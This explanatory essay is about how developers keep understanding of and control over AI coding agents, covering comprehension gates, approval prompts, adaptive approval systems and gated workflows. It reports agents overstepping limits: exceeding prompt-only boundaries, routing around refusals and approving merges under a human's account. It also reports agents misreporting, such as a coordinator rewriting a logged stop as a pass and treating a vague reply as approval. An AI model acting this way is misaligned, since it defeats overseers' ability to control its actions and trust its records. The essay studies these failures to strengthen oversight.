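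The gate blocked each piece of generated code until the participant explained in their own words why it worked. A different model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5 and let the code through at 3 or higher. A score of 3 required some account of cause and effect, not just a description of what the code did. If the explanation fell short, the model replied with questions that hinted at what was missing. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to get each piece of code through.

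Then the experimenter switched off the AI and planted a bug in everyone's application. The bug made a course appear on the student's list before the database had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix it.

| Group | Average building time | Score on tests of the application | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88.4 minutes | 65.2% | 18 of 26 |
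| AI without the gate | 48.2 minutes | 92.4% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with the gate | 64.6 minutes | 89.1% | 16 of 26 |

Building took about a third longer with the gate, but was still much faster than without AI. The gap in repairs between the two AI groups was 38 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 14 to 63 points, so the benefit was probably real but could be modest.

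The trial may also overstate the gate's benefit. The gate's standard prompt was about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the application keeps track of), and the planted bug was in those updates, so the gate group had in effect practised for the test. A bug in the search box might have produced a smaller gap. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that simply slowing people down could account for some of the effect. The participants were novices, and they fixed the bug straight after building, so the trial doesn't show what an experienced developer would remember a month later.

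At first, 72% of the gate group found the gate annoying. Some tried to get past it by rewording the request or the code, and these attempts made up 62% of the rejected explanations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into explanation boxes, and that if the deadline stays the same, a compulsory step may leave people less time to think about the most serious cases. So it would make sense for the events site to require an explanation for changes to refunds but not for changes to a button's colour.

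Some people question the AI without being forced to. In the group with free use of AI, the six who fixed the bug had asked for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the others. Sankaranarayanan also reports that participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked only explanatory questions, and never requested code, scored at least 65% on the quiz. In both studies people chose how to work, so those who asked may have been better at learning anyway. Such a difference between people could also explain the link that Balepur and colleagues found between accepting edits file by file and better comprehension.

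### Predicting before seeing the answer

Teachers have long used self-explanation, in which learners explain the material in their own words. *ExplainRoute* (2026) calls it one of the most robust learning strategies in cognitive science, with benefits across subjects and ages. It is less clear which version works when an AI has written the code.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared several of these techniques among students in a data structures course. In Lead-and-Reveal, students had to work out what the program should do next before the tool showed that line of code. In Trace-and-Predict, students saw the code and predicted the values of variables as it ran. Other students had to explain the code, put shuffled lines in order or fix planted errors. A comparison group received the code with an explanation. Afterwards, everyone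 wrote similar programs without AI.

In the first study, with 82 students, the Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3 on those programs, compared with 31.5 for the comparison group. But each group had only 10 or 11 students, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, 42 students tried the plain version and improved versions of both techniques. Trace-and-Predict averaged 64.3, the plain version 57.6 and Lead-and-Reveal 55.0, again without a significant difference. Lead-and-Reveal took 1.8 times as long as the plain version, and Trace-and-Predict took 2.7 times as long.

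Of the three versions, only Lead-and-Reveal produced a significant correlation between students' confidence and their scores. But the correlation was just 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the plain version, so it is weak evidence that the technique helps people notice what they don't know.

The difference between these results and the success of the Explanation Gate may come from the tests. The gate group repaired a program they had just built, while these students had to write or complete programs on their own. Answering questions about one program may help people understand that program without making them much better programmers. Understanding the program could be enough for a developer who has to maintain the events site.

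### Forcing people to think about AI advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people when they are about to accept an AI's work. The idea came to AI from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several with 199 people who were making decisions with AI advice. The interruptions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but they did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. So the people most likely to accept an agent's work without checking it may also gain the least from being interrupted.

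Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to plans. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. For the refund program, such a question might be whether a step assumes that an event's start time never changes. A second group had to say what would happen if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

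People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered what-if questions accepted the most. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the people who had no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group without questions. The paper recommends assumption questions, but its evidence doesn't show that they are better than asking no questions. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so their preferences are a poor basis for choosing which questions to use.

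### A quiz on the refund rule

An agent that writes the code, the explanation and the quiz can repeat one mistake in all three, just as it can in a specification and its tests. A developer who gives the wrong answer then passes the quiz. Sankaranarayanan had a model from a different company judge the explanations because models tend to favour their own output. That should make the marking less lenient, but two models can still misread something in the same way.

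It is safer to get the answers by running the program. The developer predicts what it will do in a concrete case, and then the agent runs that case. Where possible, the cases should come from the developer, a colleague or the regression set, because an agent that has overlooked moved events won't include them in the cases it writes.

The short example below uses the current rule: "full refund if cancelled at least 24 hours before the start time shown when the customer cancelled, otherwise half". Every ticket costs £40. The developer should give a reason with each answer, since they could often guess correctly between £20 and £40.

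1. An event starts at 20:00 on Friday. A customer cancels at 20:00 on Thursday. How much do they get back?
2. An event is due to start at 18:00 on Saturday. On Thursday, the organiser moves it to 10:00 on Saturday. A customer cancels at 11:00 on Friday. How much do they get back?
3. An agent changes the program to use each event's current start time. Asha cancelled 30 hours ahead and her event never moved. Ben cancelled 26 hours ahead and Carla 10 hours ahead, and both their events then moved a day later. Whose refund changes?
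4. A customer cancels ten minutes after the event has begun. How much do they get back?

| Question | Answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40, because exactly 24 hours is enough | Thinking the customer needs more than 24 hours |
| 2 | £20, because the customer saw the new time and had 23 hours left | Thinking the program always uses the original start time |
| 3 | Only Carla's, which rises from £20 to £40 | Thinking that every moved event changes the refund |
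| 4 | £20, because the rule says "otherwise half" | Thinking the program refuses refunds once an event has begun |

The developer could answer a recall question, such as which start time the program uses, by copying from the explainer without seeing what the answer means for Carla. The developer may also learn from the fourth question that the rule is wrong. If they predict £0 and the program pays £20, they have misunderstood the program, but they may well decide that £0 is what they want. The table lists what the rule requires, so if the program's answer differs from the table, the developer has found a bug.

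Nobody has tested this quiz, and the poor results for what-if questions about plans are a reason not to expect too much of it. Unlike with plans, though, the developer can check these answers immediately by running the program.

### Small interactive models

Agents can also build environments for the developer to experiment in. Litt calls these micro-worlds, after the educator Seymour Papert, who wanted children to learn mathematics by living in a "Mathland". While writing an interpreter for the programming language Prolog, Litt had Claude build a debugger that let him move back and forth through a program's execution and see the interpreter's state at each step. Fixing bugs with it also gave him a general feel for the system, which he would have missed if he had asked an agent to fix them.

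He did something similar when he moved his website to a new framework. Claude had written a script that seemed to work, but he couldn't tell what it did by reading it. So he asked for a page that showed the old and new sites side by side and carried out the move one step at a time as he clicked. He says this gave him about as much understanding as doing the work by hand would have, in much less time.

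For refunds, an agent could build a timeline on which the developer drags the cancellation time and the event's start time and watches the refund change. The page must call the real refund program, because if the agent writes a second copy of the rule for the page, the developer will learn how the copy behaves. Developers also see only the cases they think to try, and Litt himself warns that interactive features can be "slop" when they don't reveal anything. His examples are persuasive, but they are one enthusiast's account.

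Storey has built a prototype for guided tours of a system. Each tour connects a user's need with the design decisions, code, tests and open questions behind it. AI suggests stops and looks for outdated ones, while people choose what matters and write the story. Writing a tour takes more effort than generating one, but the person who writes it has to know why the parts belong together. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) pursues a similar aim with a graph inside the code editor, meant to help developers keep track of a project as an agent's changes pile up.

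### Writing the central part by hand

Mario Zechner, who created Pi, a framework for building agents, recommends that people write a system's architecture and the interfaces between its parts by hand. On the events site, the developer might write the few lines that determine whether a refund is full or half, and leave the web pages, emails and payment code to the agent.

This method has more evidence behind it than most of the others, though the evidence is indirect. Oertel and colleagues found that people located errors faster in code they had written themselves. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, the group without AI fixed the planted bug slightly more often than the gate group, but its applications met far fewer requirements after 90 minutes. Neither study tested people who wrote only the important part themselves. Willison agrees with Zechner about the problem but is not convinced that writing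 by hand is the best solution.

The developer also has to know in advance which part is central. They might write the refund calculation carefully but let the agent decide how the site stores start times, which is where the mistake about moved events came from. *Epistemological Debt* suggests that anyone new to a codebase, however experienced, should work things out by hand before generating code in it, which would at least help them recognise the central parts.

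### Limits on generated code

Zechner also advises developers to let agents generate no more code in a day than the developers can properly review. He argues that people make mistakes too, but they write slowly enough to limit how many enter a system each day. Agents remove that limit, and small errors can build up before anyone feels the effects.

If someone can carefully read 200 lines an hour and has two hours a day for it, the limit would be 400 lines a day. The agent would be idle for much of the day, so a company that measures output is unlikely to accept this for long. Zechner's advice comes from experience and hasn't been tested in a trial like the Explanation Gate's.

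The number of lines is also a crude measure of how much there is to understand. A thousand lines of translated button labels may need only a quick look, while the change from the current start time to the one the customer saw could be five lines long and take an afternoon to understand. Litt's quiz sets a more flexible limit, because the developer can go on to the next change as soon as they understand the current one.

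## Keeping decisions in human hands

A developer could pass every quiz on the refund program and still find that the agent had changed the refund rule overnight. Understanding the program gives the developer control only if the agent must leave certain decisions to them and they can undo what it does in the meantime.

### Limits, approval points, reversals and records

A developer can restrict an agent before it starts work. On the events site, the developer might let the agent edit the refund pages but give it no access to the account that pays customers. They could also state the limit in the prompt, which helps, but the agent may still exceed it. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a pilot study in which a coding agent never went beyond its task when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do. When the researchers removed that passage, the agent went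 beyond its task in 17.1% of runs. In another study they cite, agents exceeded limits that existed only in the prompt, and one worked for 67 rounds when the limit was 30. Withholding the password is therefore safer for something like the payment account.

A person can be asked to approve a command, a plan or a release, but refusing may block less than they think. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued by another method. They couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary they had meant to set. A developer who wants to rule out a result, not just one command, has to set a limit that covers that result.

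The developer also needs to be able to stop the agent and reverse its work. Version control restores old code in seconds, but it can't recall an email or a refund that has reached a customer's bank. A delay makes some of these actions reversible. If the site held every refund for a day before paying it, the developer would have that day to notice a mistake.

Finally, people need to be able to find out who decided what. Abdo and Brom cite a fintech start-up that began requiring approval from someone other than a change's author. In 71 of the next 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Anyone reading the history would have assumed that the lead had approved those changes. Agents therefore need their own accounts, and a useful record also includes what a human approver saw when approving a change.

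### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The paper describes four forms of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, developers configured it. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives.
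- They planned with the agent and broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately.
- They monitored the agent as it worked, though rarely. Most never went looking at its reasoning, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.
- They reviewed the result afterwards, which was the form they discussed most.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and short. Developers who now leave agents running for hours have more reason to monitor them. But two participants found that correcting an agent mid-task was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

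Developers felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent could change other parts of it while fixing the one they had complained about. If a 300-line change needs four fixes, that means reading up to 1,500 lines. Developers could save time by comparing each version with the last one they read, although a small edit can affect code that hasn't changed.

To cope, the developers took four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said.

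Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent does. That seems fair, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Skimming can at least reveal a missing file. Using the plan as a record of what the agent did is harder to defend, because the plan doesn't show where the agent departed from it. A tool could list the files the agent changed that weren't in the plan, and the list would take less time to read than the plan.

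### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. A better test is how users respond to dangerous commands.

Anthropic had a research company run that test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to the model that screens actions in auto mode. The counts it published imply the following:

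| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

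Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, had less at stake. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop within a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. Auto mode also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, it missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, mostly because it wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

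Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of them. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one, so the figure doesn't measure how many plans were bad. Still, plans are easier to judge because they are in ordinary language and concern what the developer wants, whereas a command may give the developer nothing to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information (some reports involved both).

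People who review code carefully may be less careful with commands. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

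People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more autonomy with experience. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the same data show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped approving routine actions and started stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. This works only if they notice problems, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched the agent.

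Reviewers of finished code also approve more as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But they didn't measure inspection directly. They counted comments, and a reviewer who inspects good code closely has less to comment on. Agents improved during the study, which did not measure the quality of the code.

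One remedy is to ask people for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed environment the agent can't reach out of, cuts Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A misconfigured sandbox protects nothing, but a developer can check the configuration once, when they are fresh. Choosing "always allow" also removes prompts, but by letting the agent do more.

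### An agent that learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe an experimental coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. They first surveyed 21 developers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected came up.

The developer can give Hedwig hard limits, such as never writing to a certain folder. Ordinary software enforces these, so the model can't talk its way round them. For everything else, Hedwig learns from what the developer does. It records approvals, refusals, corrections, changes to plans, the results of tests and how carefully the developer reviews each change. It stores corrections as short notes for the model to read in later tasks. Separately, it calculates a score for each action the agent proposes, using logistic regression:

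*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃))

The *x*s describe the action, including how many lines it changes, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The *w*s are weights, and *b* is a constant. After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights to move *p* for that action towards 1 if the developer approved it and towards 0 if they refused. Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after five approved changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after three refusals.

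In the team's demonstration, Hedwig carried out actions scoring above 0.90 without notifying the developer. It also carried out those scoring between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them for the developer to inspect afterwards. It stopped to ask only when the score was below 0.20. These thresholds are surprisingly permissive, because if the score *p* is a good estimate of the chance of approval, an action scoring 0.25 goes ahead even though the developer would refuse it three times out of four. Plans that changed several files still needed approval whatever the score.

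The evaluation used two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig a made-up history of either a cautious or a permissive developer, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to approve.

| Simulated developer | Changes that needed a question | Hedwig asked about | Claude Code asked about |
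|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2 of the 4 |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code changed the form of two functions without asking, although its instructions were to ask first. This is the test's most useful result because it is another case of a written instruction failing to restrain an agent. Otherwise the test establishes little, since the team ran each condition only once and no real developer took part. Four of the 11 questions Hedwig asked the permissive developer were unnecessary, which would be irritating over a working day.

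### Learning from careless approvals

A system that learns from approvals will also learn from careless ones. In the evaluation, Hedwig requested approval less often, and stopped requiring it for low-risk plans, if the developer had approved at least 90% of past requests. A developer with the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports would meet that threshold even if they hadn't read the requests.

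Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval reveals. Suppose people approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the command is safe by only about 1.12 (0.97 ÷ 0.864), while a refusal multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by about 4.5 (0.136 ÷ 0.03). After 50 prompts, people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, so an approval multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.02, and five in a row by only 1.11. These estimates are only illustrative because they combine data from real users and paid testers, but they suggest that an agent should learn far more from refusals and corrections than from approvals.

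A wrong lesson can also be hard to correct. Once Hedwig stops asking about a kind of change, the developer has fewer chances to refuse one. They can still read the summary at the end of each session and revoke a permission, but someone who approved requests without reading them probably won't read the summary either. Hedwig's record of how carefully people review might help, but the evaluation didn't test this because none of the simulated developers was careless.

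Such a system would be safer if it asked for approval less often only where mistakes are easy to fix. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether the developer could reverse a change. Until it does, 50 quick approvals of text edits could make it less likely to ask before deleting a table of refunds, unless the developer has set a hard limit.

### A workflow with approval at every stage

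Abdo and Brom studied a stricter arrangement. Before the agent starts work, the user approves a record of the main decision, then a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. One agent coordinates the work and gives each task to another, which may change only the files listed for that task. After each group of tasks, the coordinator looks for changes that were not declared in any task and is supposed to stop if it finds any. Almost all these controls are instructions to the model they constrain.

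The two researchers designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs, so the study is as much about their own habits as about the agent's behaviour. It covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, including software, books and the paper itself.

An agent that both runs a check and decides what to do about it can easily find a reason to continue. The coordinator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped the work for only four of them. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and only one from an agent carrying out a task. In one case the coordinator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite it as a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the coordinator continued the work.

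The coordinator also mistook a vague reply for human approval. It had asked whether to keep the original figures in a chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors replied vaguely about redoing some changes, and the coordinator added four tasks. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved them, but the coordinator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking again. The authors later ordered it to put the old figures back. This might not have happened under a simple rule that an agent has no approval if it offers two options and the answer names neither.

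Abdo and Brom do not count how often they rejected or changed something at an approval point, so it is unclear whether the approvals made a difference. The nearest evidence concerns lessons that agents proposed to save for later projects. When an agent presented eight of these one at a time, Abdo and Brom approved three and refused five. In another project, they approved a whole set at once. The second set may have been better, but people probably think harder about proposals presented one at a time than about a list.

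### The operator of the healthcare platform

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied shows what a person can control without reading any code. Its operator, who had no software training, approved or revised each proposed approach before the agent started, and then tried the result in a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval. Agents could suggest lessons for the project's permanent instructions, but she decided which to keep. The agents had no access to patients' live data.

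Her control was therefore strongest where an agent's work became permanent or began to affect people. She could also judge much of what she approved, because she knew how a healthcare practice books appointments and pays its staff, and could see whether a page followed the same process.

She couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished, and had to rely on checks that sometimes gave false reassurance. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting the platform. The error did so much harm because the monitor had permission to act on its classifications. If it had been limited to sending alerts, the result would have been a false alarm.

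The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed, so she had the agent recreate a fault and confirmed that the test failed. The same idea could work for the backups. An agent could restore last night's copy to an empty system, and she could look for an appointment she had booked the day before. This would let her check whether she had a working backup without knowing how backups work.

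The operator helped create the process that the study describes, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform was secure or had fewer faults than it would have had otherwise.

### Which decisions need a person

A person needs to make decisions about purpose, such as the choice between single-blind and double-blind review, because no test can settle them. An agent's guess may be good enough for the wording of a button, but not for a refund policy, which the owner has to live with and explain to customers. People also have fewer chances to intervene when they hand over these decisions. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the agent took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

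Irreversible actions are a harder case. Nobody can repair a mistake afterwards, which is the usual argument for having a person approve them. But the testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, so asking a tired person to approve an action may add almost nothing. A person's approval is worth having if the requests are rare, describe the consequences and leave time to think. For example, a request should ask "Delete 4,200 refund records, with no backup?" instead of showing a line of code, so that a developer can answer it. An automatic check should look at the action as well. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

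A person needs to approve any change to a rule because the change will apply to cases nobody has seen yet, and the saved tests will then check later work against it. The agent can apply a 24-hour cancellation rule to 1,000 cancellations without asking, but changing the limit to 48 hours alters what the business owes everyone who cancels between those limits.

Somebody also has to accept the remaining risk. An agent might estimate that one refund in 1,000 will be wrong after the next release. It can't work out from the code whether that rate is acceptable, because the answer depends on who would lose money, how quickly the site could repay them and what a delay would cost. The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to do so, which the developer may not have. A developer working on someone else's site can recommend a release date but can't decide for the owner that some customers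 may lose money.

Other decisions can go to automatic checks if the answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Examples are whether the code follows the approved rule, whether the refund and the amount kept add up to the price, and whether the agent changed a file outside its task. A check can run thousands of times without fatigue. Auto mode's success rate, for instance, didn't fall as sessions got longer. The check needs to run outside the agent's control, and someone needs to have seen it report a failure when it should.

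Keeping policy decisions in human hands is difficult because the agent usually decides which choices are policy and which are technical. When it chose between the old and new start times for a moved event, it was changing the refund policy, but the choice would have looked like a technical detail about which column to read. Asking the agent to list every choice that affects what a customer pays or sees would catch some of these policy changes, and limiting which files it may change without approval would catch others.

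### Approval without comprehension

A person who approves something they don't understand still has some control, because they can refuse it. The agent has to wait for their approval, and lawyers and managers often approve work whose details they couldn't explain. The healthcare operator couldn't read her platform's code, but she could keep a bad booking page away from patients.

She did understand the consequences, though, and her answer depended on them. If the booking page had been wrong, she would probably have refused it. We can test the claim by comparing a person's chance of approving a good proposal with their chance of approving a bad one. They influence what gets through only to the extent that the first is larger. For the tired testers, who approved about 95% of dangerous commands, the two chances were almost equal. They could refuse but rarely did when it mattered, so replacing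 them with automatic approval would have changed little.

By this test, a person who approves something without understanding any of it doesn't control the content of the decision. They can still stop everything, which is useful if they learn of a problem some other way. They also take the blame, and this can make matters worse, because people who see their name in the record may assume that someone checked. The developer who shipped the feature in Go had read every line, and his approval would still have been weak evidence that the code was right.

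People sometimes need to understand only a little to stay in control of a decision. To approve the rule about moved events, the developer needs to know that the customer who cancelled 30 hours ahead gets £40 and the one who cancelled 20 hours ahead gets £20. They don't need to know how the database stores the two start times, as long as a reliable check confirms that the program pays those amounts.

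A team can measure *b* for its own approval points by planting mistakes. Every few weeks, a colleague could slip a plan with a 22-hour limit into the queue and see whether the developer sends it back. If the developer approves ten of these plans in a row, the developer is very unlikely to be catching more than about a quarter of them (someone who caught 26% would miss all ten only one time in 20). The colleague must withdraw each faulty plan before the agent can build it.
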